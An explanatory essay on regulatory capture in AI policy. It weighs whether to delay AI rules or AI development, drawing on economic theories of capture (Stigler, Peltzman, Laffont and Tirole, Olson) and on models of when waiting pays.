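# Regulatory capture, concentrated power and the danger of waiting for good AI governance

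## The argument and its terms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. In debates about artificial intelligence, the idea mostly bears on when to act. Some people want to delay AI laws until lawmakers understand the technology better, or to delay the most powerful AI until governments are fit to govern it. Critics of both kinds of delay reply that institutions may be weaker by then, and governments may be unable to act on what they have learned. Companies could use the time to win over their regulators, and money and political influence could become so concentrated that no outside body can overrule those who hold them.

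That reply depends on several separate claims, and people who accept one often reject another. It also matters what people propose to delay.

### Two kinds of waiting

Waiting to regulate means delaying rules until more is known about the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a strong case against hasty AI law. It borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is never put into words. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to know what the sensors can do, how much risk people in each community will tolerate, and how they trade safety against convenience. Scientists have studied alcohol for at least a century and still disagree about moderate drinking, so Dickinson doubts that legislators can do better with generative AI. In the meantime, courts can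 apply the old general law of fraud, contract and civil wrongs to new machines.

This argument supports more than waiting. If no legislature can ever collect the knowledge, waiting five more years won't help, and technology-specific statutes should stay rare permanently. The ordinary wait-and-see position assumes that legislatures will eventually get the information. An essay in Just Security, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, described most states as taking this position and gave their fear of driving innovation abroad as a main reason.

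Waiting to build means delaying the technology until institutions are fit to govern it. A clear example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), 64% of Americans in the institute's polling wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which the halt could last for decades.

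"Waiting" can mean delaying the development of AI or delaying its regulation, and the two positions have little else in common. A delay in development requires strong rules right away, because a halt has to be enforced. People who want to delay regulation normally want development to continue, because the knowledge needed to regulate comes from using the technology.

While lawmakers study how to regulate AI, companies grow, hire lobbyists and gain customers who depend on them. These companies also hold much of the information that lawmakers are waiting for, and can choose what to show. This is information capture, the influence an industry gains by controlling what policymakers know and which problems they discuss. Delaying regulation could therefore leave regulators weaker and with a slanted picture of the technology.

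The danger in waiting to build AI until the science has settled and the institutions are ready is that somebody has to decide when those conditions are met, and an industry can capture the decision-maker too. Under pressure, the deciding body might declare the conditions met too early. Or it might freeze the field at a point that suits today's leaders, who could keep selling their existing models while newcomers could not train rivals. A halt also requires an authority that can inspect data centres and police research, which is a large grant of political power. The institutions may also fail to improve during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains a formal model in which, if computing power stays fixed, a pause in which nothing is learned only adds exposure to risk.

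*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) connects the two questions. It is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide they must, and recommends cheap steps now to preserve that option. The option depends heavily on governments being able to find and monitor AI chips. In effect, governments would regulate early so that waiting to build remains possible later.

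### What counts as capture

The most useful definition of capture here comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of American AI policy. A policy outcome counts as capture only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

If AI companies persuade a ministry to drop a reporting rule that produced only useless paperwork, they have influenced the ministry without capturing it. A foolish subsidy that enriches a chip maker is bad policy, but it isn't capture if the legislature passed it without any industry contact. Some industry involvement is even desirable, because regulators need the expertise.

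Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher bar. They require that regulation turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and that the industry bring this about through its own "intent and action". To prove capture, a researcher should:

- state what the public interest is, definitely enough that someone could show the statement to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest;
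- show that the industry deliberately sought the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Researchers often skip the last step and offer a motive instead. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to American workplace limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they valued the cost as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that the limits could have survived because of inertia, the many obstacles to changing any American law, or public support. They concede that their standard will miss some real capture, but think over-diagnosis is far more common.

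That caution applies with some force to AI, because every participant has a motive. Companies accuse one another of seeking capture, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that seem to serve the accuser. People also disagree about what AI regulation is for, so honest observers can differ over whether the same law meets the first half of the definition.

Capture can make rules weaker or stricter. Weakening capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive", leaves rules absent, feeble or unenforced. They give as plausible examples the rulings by two federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s that exempted national banks and federal savings institutions from state mortgage laws. Overriding state law with a national law or policy in this way is called preemption. Entry-blocking capture produces strict rules that protect established firms from new rivals. George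 Stigler, the economist whose 1971 essay founded the modern theory, used occupational licences as an example. An AI counterpart would be to require a licence for training large models, on terms that only today's frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, could afford.

Much of the disagreement over waiting comes from people having different kinds of regulatory capture in mind. Dickinson fears that large technology firms will write the rules and shut out competitors. If so, waiting to regulate denies them that chance. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak regulation or none. If they are right, the absence of rules may itself be a result of capture, and "wait and see" may be what the industry lobbied for. But a legislature that waits because it doesn't know what to do has not been captured under either definition.

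Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss stress that a regulator can lean toward an industry and still leave the public better off than no regulator would. So an argument against early AI rules based on capture has to show that companies would bend the rules so far that the public would be better off without them.

### Power and accountability

Concentration of power is a shift of economic or political control to fewer people or organisations. Economic power is control over resources that others need. AI research is one example. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014. By 2022, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited in the Just Security essay, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Google alone spent about as much on its subsidiary DeepMind as the $1.5 billion the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research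 in 2021. A university scientist who wants to work at that scale now needs a company's money or computers.

Political power is the ability to make or change decisions that bind everyone else. A parliament holds it by law, but a company can hold some in practice. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes large technology companies threatening to withdraw services from entire regions to win concessions from governments. In such cases, control of a service gives a company a say over the law. The paper also raises the concern that a small group within a state might use AI to control institutions that currently need the cooperation of many people.

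Accountability is the ability of outsiders to learn what a powerful body does, judge it and impose consequences. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes it as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, such as a court or parliament, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal or informal consequences. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and her public career collapsed in the process. An AI company that voluntarily publishes a safety report is being transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can question the report and act on the answers.

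Regulatory capture and concentrated power can occur separately. A company may dominate its market without influencing its regulator, while a licensed profession with thousands of small practitioners may have a lot of influence over its own. The worry about AI is that capture and concentration will reinforce each other and that accountability will decline as both grow.

### The Collingridge dilemma

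The standard account of why timing is hard comes from British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can steer it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Control becomes harder because people arrange other things around the technology. Firms invest in equipment, competitors race to improve the existing design and stop exploring others, and experts attached to it resist criticism. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering the record since the 1970s, adds that groups with an interest in the technology's survival form around it and obstruct regulation. Only some of this is capture, since customers who rely on a product may have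 good reasons to oppose restrictions.

The dilemma by itself gives as much reason to fear acting in ignorance as to fear acting late. The capture argument adds a reason to fear acting late. Change is already harder by then, and the officials who could order it may also no longer want to.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that society can cheaply reverse. He recommended keeping several technical options open, avoiding large fixed costs, and choosing systems in which people discover mistakes quickly. Making AI rules easy to revise would apply this remedy for ignorance to law, but it may increase the risk of capture because lobbyists could also get the rules changed more easily.

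### Four premises

Set out in full, the reply to those who would wait needs four premises:

1. An industry can capture the bodies that govern it.
2. The risk of capture grows while society waits.
3. The damage is hard to undo.
4. Governing sooner would be less exposed to capture than governing later.

The argument loses most of its force if any one of these four conditions fails. For example, if the risk stays flat, delay adds nothing to it, and if a later government can easily repair the damage, the risk hardly matters. Even if all four hold, the value of waiting must still be weighed against the capture risk during the wait. The value of waiting is the expected gain from deciding later with better information. The capture risk is the probability that a body able to act well today can no longer do so when the information arrives, together with how much harm that would do.

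Economic theory and past cases bear on whether industries capture their regulators. In a much-quoted letter of 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the older the commission overseeing the railroads grew, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome and doesn't establish that the commission behaved that way. The letter is also awkward for people who want AI regulation soon, because Olney expected the commission's bias to grow with age, and an agency founded early would have more time to develop one.

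Testing whether the risk grows with time requires market data, records of lobbying and election spending, and the outcomes of actual bills. As a baseline, most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. Time can also favour those seeking regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that advocates of environmental controls often lose the first round or two and then win, as the harm becomes more visible and the remedies cheaper. This pattern holds best where the physical causes of harm are familiar, and the article counts diffuse, weakly defined technologies among the harder cases. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a future in which the leading developers' advantage fades and power probably disperses to individuals. It also describes a "governance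 window" before then, when large developers are still ahead and regulators can target their rules better, which is a reason to act early even if this more hopeful forecast is right.

Barnett rates AI companies' political influence as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that the lasting damage may come less from capture itself than from what happens while it lasts. Barnett also says that company influence worsens the effects of dependence. Past reforms of captured agencies are evidence that capture can be reversed, as is the present ability of courts, legislatures and the press to hold companies and governments to account.

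The claim that earlier action is safer from capture is the most directly disputed. Dickinson argues nearly the reverse, that lawmakers who know little turn to the companies for expertise, and the companies present their own practices as the standard for everyone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator would attract pressure from lawyers, educators, the healthcare industry and others whose livelihoods AI threatens, though it also observes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Even CFG, which wants governments to move fast, notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, and warns that it will be hard to amend and may commit institutions to an approach that does not suit how AI develops. The claim is difficult to test because no one can observe the same technology regulated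 both early and late. The nearest substitutes are to compare industries that were regulated at different stages, or to compare the United States and the European Union on AI.

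## Economic theories of how regulators are captured

Since the 1960s, economists have offered several explanations for why an industry can get its way with regulators even though the public always outnumbers it. These explanations differ on how complete capture usually is and which conditions make it more likely.

### Small groups and large ones

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule that would cost five firms $400 million each and give 200 million people benefits worth $20 each. The rule can fail even though it would give the public $4 billion in benefits and cost the industry $2 billion, leaving society $2 billion better off.

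If a firm could cut the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points by spending $10 million on lobbying, it would save $20 million on average, so the spending would pay even if the other four firms did nothing. A citizen with the same influence per dollar who donated $10 in favour of the rule would raise its chance of passing by one in 20 million. With $20 at stake, the citizen would gain about a ten-thousandth of a cent on average.

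If every citizen gave one dollar, they would have $200 million, four times what the five firms would spend at $10 million each. But each citizen gets the $20 if the rule passes, whether or not they gave anything. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics describes it as the basic obstacle to collective action. Mancur Olson made it the centre of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued against the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it much as one person would. Firms can free-ride on one another too, but five firms can easily see who isn't paying, and each has enough at stake to act alone.

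The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected that Olson's argument conflicts with empirical research, and that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. A committed minority can sometimes overcome the handicap that Olson identified in large groups. A few thousand donors who care about the safety rule for reasons beyond their own $20, or one wealthy foundation, might be enough to sustain a campaign for it, even if most of the 200 million people give nothing. The nonprofits that campaign about AI risk work roughly like this.

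### What industries want from the state

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated politics as a market in which industries can supply the votes and money that political parties need. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone who would grant them. People who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards won't provide enough support at the next election to offset this opposition, because few of them know how their representative voted. Learning about each policy takes more effort than it is worth to them.

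Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and thought the same theory could explain them. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article, although the article is now closely tied to the idea.

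In Stigler's account, industries want four main things from the state: cash, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and enforcement of fixed prices. He expected powerful industries to prefer barriers over cash. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies. But the limits were worth more to existing refiners because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner it attracted. Stigler also cited bank regulators, who had used their control over deposit insurance to cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60%, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a new major airline since 1938.

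This is the source of the worry that AI companies will ask for licences. But Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get. One limit, which counts against this worry, is that small firms usually have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government handed out the oil quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest got 3.8%. A licensing scheme for AI might likewise include generous terms for small developers, who can also complain to legislators.

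Stigler was more tentative about which industries win. He wrote that economics had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and he offered only a "plausible" conjecture that more concentrated industries can invest more in getting the laws they want. People who apply his theory to AI often state this conjecture as an established result.

### Why politicians hold something back

Industries seldom get everything they want from regulation, as they would if they could buy it. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, explained why with a model of a politician who needs support from both the industry and the voters.

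Suppose the politician sets the price *p* that an industry may charge. A higher price brings in more profit, and the industry rewards the politician for it. It also annoys voters. The politician keeps raising the price until the support gained from the industry just equals the support lost among voters:

*a* × *g*(*p*) = *v*

Here *g*(*p*) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, *a* is the political support that each dollar of profit buys, and *v* is the support lost among voters because of the higher price. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so *g*(*p*) is zero there. A small cut from that price would cost the industry almost nothing but would still win support from voters. The politician therefore does better by setting a price below the monopoly level, which is why capture is only partial in this model.

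Public attention raises *v*. If a scandal makes more voters notice the price, the politician moves toward what consumers want. If nobody is watching, *v* is close to zero and the industry gets nearly everything it wants, as in Stigler's account. The same reasoning applies to the safety rule, with leniency in place of price. A politician who hears from five angry firms and a moderately interested public will probably pass a weaker rule that spares the firms their most expensive duties but still gives voters some of what they want.

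In Peltzman's model, capture depends on circumstances that change from year to year, so a delay in governing AI could end during a period of public alarm or one of indifference.

### Paying a regulator to stay quiet

Stigler and Peltzman said little about the agencies that do the regulating, but Laffont and Tirole (1991) focus on them in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. A legislature employs an agency to find out things about a firm that the legislature can't, and that knowledge also gives the agency something to sell.

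In a simple version of the theory, a firm has either high or low costs, and the legislature can't tell which. It therefore has to let the firm charge enough to survive with high costs, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference as extra profit. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that costs are low. Its official can either give the proof to the legislature, which then cuts the price, or claim to have found nothing. The official can't forge evidence, so the only way to help the firm is to hide proof of low costs.

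Let *R* be the extra profit that the firm keeps if the proof stays hidden. The firm will pay up to *R* for silence. Let *k* be the value that the official gets from each dollar the firm spends. It is normally less than one, because bribes are illegal and have to travel by awkward routes. Let *s* be the official's reward for handing over the proof, beyond what they would receive for reporting nothing. The official reports honestly only if

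*s* ≥ *k* × *R*

If *R* is $100 million and *k* is five cents on the dollar, the reward has to be at least $5 million. No government pays its inspectors that much. A government can instead try to lower *k*, for example by restricting the jobs that officials may take afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, describe how firms can get money to lenient officials without a bribe, by promising them lucrative future jobs.

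It can also lower *R*. Laffont and Tirole found that governments facing this danger should reduce the stakes that interest groups have in regulation and should use low-powered incentives, under which a firm keeps only a small share of any money it saves. This makes the regulator harder to capture because the firm has less to hide, but it sacrifices some efficiency because the firm also has less reason to cut costs.

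In a working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole rejected Stigler's idea that regulation goes to whichever group will pay the most. In their theory, a group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because an official can serve that group by hiding evidence. A consumer group that wants the evidence reported can't buy anything comparable, because an honest official would have reported it anyway. This claim is more specific than Olson's, and more worrying for AI, whose developers know far more about it than any legislature does.

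### Influence without payment

An official can also end up serving an industry without getting anything in return. Wei and colleagues include two ways this can happen in their catalogue of influence, both taken from legal scholars.

Wendy Wagner studied information overload, a form of information capture. A company can withhold facts from an agency, but it can also overwhelm the agency with technical comments, data and objections, all of which may be accurate. An American agency that ignores a serious comment risks losing in court, so its staff have to read every comment. Groups with small budgets stop following the proceedings, and the agency hears mainly from companies that can afford the experts. Dickinson describes a related problem. As formal rulemaking becomes slower and legally riskier, agencies turn to informal guidance and enforcement, which outsiders find harder to see and challenge.

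James Kwak described cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook. They are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, who belong to their social networks, or whom they consider superior in wealth, intellect or social standing. For example, a young official with a computer science degree may have studied with engineers who now work for AI companies, and may still meet them at parties and regard them as the most able people of their generation. If those friends think a reporting rule is pointless, the official will probably take that view seriously and feel that doing so is ordinary good judgement.

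The social influence that produces cultural capture can also favour strict rules. An official who mostly socialises with people worried about AI catastrophe may absorb their views, but this counts as capture only if the industry is behind it.

Paying inspectors more or limiting the jobs they can take later would do little about either problem. Wei and colleagues suggest bringing people from outside the industry into the process early, and requiring reports that let regulators check what companies tell them. They found no ready remedy for cultural capture and called for more research.

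### Why accusations are hard to prove

Carpenter and Moss require proof that policy moved away from a stated public interest and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Stigler's own evidence shows how demanding this standard is.

By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and Stigler suspected that the railroads had influenced the limits. He found that states tended to allow heavier trucks if trucks were common on farms, if more of their highways had good surfaces, or if the average rail shipment travelled far, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. These three features accounted for about half the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

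The result for rail hauls is what one would expect if railroads had shaped the law. But heavy trucks do damage poor roads, so some of the limits served the public, and a correlation can't show what any railroad did. Better evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations and to 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. A truck wears out the road just as much in either case, but it competes with the railroad only if it connects two stations, so the rule's most likely purpose by far was to protect the railroad.

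Stigler's study of occupational licensing provides weaker evidence. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities. Across eleven occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. Even a perfect fit would have shown only which occupations got licences first, not whether licensing dentists or physicians harmed patients. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising explanation of regulation at the time, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

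Accusations of capture in AI policy often rest only on the fact that a bill suits a large company. Like Stigler's correlations, this doesn't show that the company influenced the bill. Peltzman's model suggests one innocent possibility, that legislators weakened the bill because their voters didn't care about it.

Some accusations of capture are also self-serving. The forum post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* warns that when an industry alleges capture to defeat a rule, people who distrust large companies are the most likely to believe it, which can turn them against a rule they might otherwise have supported.

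Carpenter and Moss's standard, however, is best at detecting open lobbying over a published text, and tends to miss capture that depends on secrecy or shared outlook. An official who hides evidence for a future employer leaves little trace, and cultural capture may involve no intent if the companies never set out to befriend anyone. Relaxing the standard to catch these cases would be a mistake, because an accusation that needs no evidence can be made against any policy. But when the likely route is hidden, failing to prove capture is weak evidence that it is absent.

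### How well AI fits the theories

A large information gap, a small number of large firms, and very fast change all make AI look prone to regulatory capture, though the effect of each is more mixed than it first appears. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes all three features, but it mainly proposes private certifying bodies that developers could choose to join.

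In Laffont and Tirole's theory, the danger comes from facts that the company knows and the legislature doesn't. AI companies have many such facts, including how their unreleased models performed in tests, what customers use the models for, and how often safeguards fail. If a bad test result would delay a profitable release, *R* is the profit from releasing on time, which could be very large. According to the *Framework*, even researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, but this ignorance is shared, so it gives nobody private information to conceal. The *Framework* proposes giving government access to models before release and publishing information about risks and usage. These measures would narrow the information gap directly, provided that somebody in government can interpret the information.

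The small number of frontier developers gives them the advantage in organising that Olson described. It also makes them easier to regulate because, as the *Framework* points out, governments can keep track of a few firms without a huge increase in capacity. A regulator with five companies to watch may get to know them well, which could improve its oversight but also make it easier to capture. But even a few firms can organise only if they want the same thing. Developers that charge for access to their models may favour a licence that would cripple open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while companies that release them will fight it.

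Fast change has the most complicated effects. The *Framework* estimated in 2025 that a capability which is expensive today will cost a tenth as much within about a year, and that developers adjust their models almost weekly. Regulators' knowledge therefore goes out of date quickly, and the companies are the obvious source of newer information. Rules go out of date as well. Some laws applied only to models above a technical threshold, and the first "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from later training, could fall below it despite being among the most capable. A fixed threshold can also come to cover small companies as ordinary models reach what used to be the frontier. Those companies may be unable to afford compliance, in which case the rule blocks entry, and someone judging only by the outcome would see capture even though nobody lobbied for that result.

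Peltzman's theory adds public attention to the list. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that is sceptical of AI safety rules, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. With so many worried voters, leaving AI unregulated should be politically risky. R Street, however, applies the theory of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers profited because legal sellers were closed. On this view, safety advocates give moral respectability to rules that established AI companies want for commercial reasons. Public concern may therefore protect against capture that weakens rules, but make capture that blocks new competitors easier. Even the protection is uncertain, because politicians respond to the issues voters focus on at elections, and many people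 who tell a pollster that AI is risky will vote on the cost of living.

I would expect weakening capture to be the easier of the two for AI companies.

Stigler found that states with many livestock farmers began licensing veterinarians later. These farmers were the veterinarians' main customers and had good reason to resist paying more. AI companies sell to large businesses, which would also object to a licence that raised prices. Weak safety rules have no such opponents, because the harm is spread thinly across the public and small developers benefit from the rules along with large ones.

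In these theories, delay raises the risk of capture only if it changes the stakes, the number of firms, the information gap or the level of attention. For example, suppose AI becomes ten times more important while the legislature waits, so that the safety rule would now cost each firm $4 billion and bring each citizen $200. Each firm can then justify far more lobbying. A citizen's expected gain from a $10 donation also rises, but only to a thousandth of a cent, so there is still no reason to donate. However, a $200 loss is more likely to make the news, and the politician in Peltzman's model would respond to that.

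### Does capture theory condemn all regulation?

Dickinson's case against AI-specific laws draws on Stigler and Olson. One objection is that the same reasoning would rule out food inspection and drug testing, since every industry has firms with more at stake than the average citizen.

Few scholars of regulation now accept such a sweeping conclusion. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) says that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses, though it calls the stronger conclusion a tempting one to draw from Stigler. In the conclusion to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter write that the more extreme diagnoses are no longer supported by compelling evidence. If some agencies are much less captured than others, it makes sense to study what protects them.

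Peltzman himself came to a more moderate reading of Stigler. He pointed out that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still favour big companies (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Large drug makers can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of business. A country may reasonably accept less competition in return for safer medicines and banks.

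A good law can be partly captured and still be worth having. The safety rule, for example, would bring the public $4 billion at a cost of $2 billion. If industry influence removed a quarter of the benefit and left the cost unchanged, the rule would still be worth $1 billion more than it cost. If influence removed more than half, the country would be better off without it. Dickinson's argument is therefore strongest against rules with small or doubtful benefits, which a little distortion can make harmful.

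Olson's logic also explains how an industry can keep itself unregulated. In the original example, five firms paid to defeat a law that would have left society $2 billion better off. Dickinson would rely on general law and the courts instead of regulation, because courts are harder to lobby than a legislature. But a person who has lost $20 won't hire a lawyer to recover it, so the courts will seldom hear about such small losses unless many victims can sue together.

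## Models of when it pays to wait

Economists have studied the value of putting off a decision since the 1970s, and since 2023 several have built models of how fast to adopt or develop AI. These models reach very different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people find out whether a technology is dangerous. They leave out regulatory capture, but it is fairly easy to add, and adding it can reverse their conclusions.

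### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses irreversible decisions, such as developing a wilderness. Suppose a dam in a wild valley would be worth 20. The untouched valley will prove to be worth either 30 or nothing, with equal odds, so it is worth 15 on average. An owner who had to decide today should build. But if a survey next year will reveal the valley's value, the owner can wait, keep the valley if it is worth 30, and build if it is worth nothing. That plan is worth 25 on average, which is 5 more than building today, minus the benefits lost in a year without the dam.

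Economists call this gain quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It disappears if the owner could remove the dam for free, or if the survey would find nothing new. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption is reasonable for a survey of a valley, but much less so for a product whose effects depend on how people use it.

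People disagree about which step in AI is irreversible. If it is releasing the technology, Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting to build. But rules can also have irreversible costs. The OECD gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. If a law made AI companies build special testing facilities, repealing it would not get the money back, which is a reason for waiting to regulate. The argument can therefore support either kind of waiting, and the choice between them depends on which mistake would be harder to undo.

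### Learning over time and learning through use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster strikes at some unknown date, every sector using it starts to suffer damage, and some can't switch back. The paper's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. People learn about the danger only as time passes, with each year without a disaster making it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

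In simplified form, a sector should switch once

*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *G* is the extra output the new technology would give the sector this year, and *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and *L* is everything a stuck sector would lose from then on. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, the disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive, and half the sectors would get stuck. A sector should switch only if this year's gain exceeds 0.5% of *L*. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8% and the required gain falls to about 0.2% of *L*.

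Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If it improves by 3.8% a year, adoption takes almost 60 years. The better technology spreads more slowly in this model because the damage grows with the technology's power, and a few years' delay matters little by comparison when the long-run benefits are enormous. This result holds only if the damage would be larger than the technology's output. For milder harms, faster improvement favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values for these parameters, so the timelines are only illustrative.

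Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at a different rate in each sector, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. A government would have to start either policy before the technology spread, so the model supports delaying the technology but not the rules.

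Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In this model harm comes to light only if people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely to show. There are two periods. In each of them, full use brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If society can reverse its adoption, full use in the first period reveals the truth, and use continues only if the technology is harmless. Full adoption is then worthwhile if

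*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0

where *μ* is again the probability of harm and *δ* is the weight given to the second period. Take a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a *δ* of 0.9. Someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt only if the probability of harm was below 33%. The chance to learn raises that limit to about 49%, so even a moderate pessimist should try the technology. If society can't reverse adoption, it may do better to adopt partially and expand later if no harm appears.

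Which model fits AI better depends on the harm. A laboratory can test before release whether an AI system helps people break into computer networks, but it can learn much less about how ten years of chatbot use will affect children.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes releasing AI to a limited number of users first. A bigger trial is more likely to produce information, but it exposes more people to harm. In the model, the developer is more optimistic about the risks than the public is, which undermines the usual economic remedy of taxing harm. A tax on actual damage would deter too little, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. A tax charged in advance would have to depend on each developer's optimism, and developers would feign pessimism to lower their bills. The regulator does better by capping the size of the trial, then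 approving or withdrawing the product. If the initial risks are small enough, it can skip the trial.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that people used to find it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. As a counterexample, they cite Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Their solution works only if the product can be withdrawn. If a release is permanent, a trial has no value in their model, and the regulator must allow or forbid the product at the start.

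### Limits on speed and risk

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both as time passes and as the technology is used. Their regulator doesn't know what an AI company is finding out, or how much the company cares about harm to others, and wants the best guarantee in the worst case. The solution is to cap how far the company may scale up its technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself, and adjusts it as it gets new information. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap allows is waiting in case bad news arrives, which also benefits the public.

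A tax would be less safe than a hard limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show in *Robust Technology Regulation* that, without a hard limit, mild optimism can lead a developer to disaster. If disasters are rare but very large, each month without one makes the developer slightly more confident. That can be enough for it to continue when a regulator with exactly the same beliefs would stop.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a government can promise to limit both risk and delay. The monthly risk of catastrophe must stay below a ceiling, and no AI milestone may arrive more than a year late, since a rival might otherwise get ahead. The government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. In the paper's main scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection. Safety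 researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if they had all of the company's computing power. They would have 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the permitted delay adds 12. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the government can't keep both promises.

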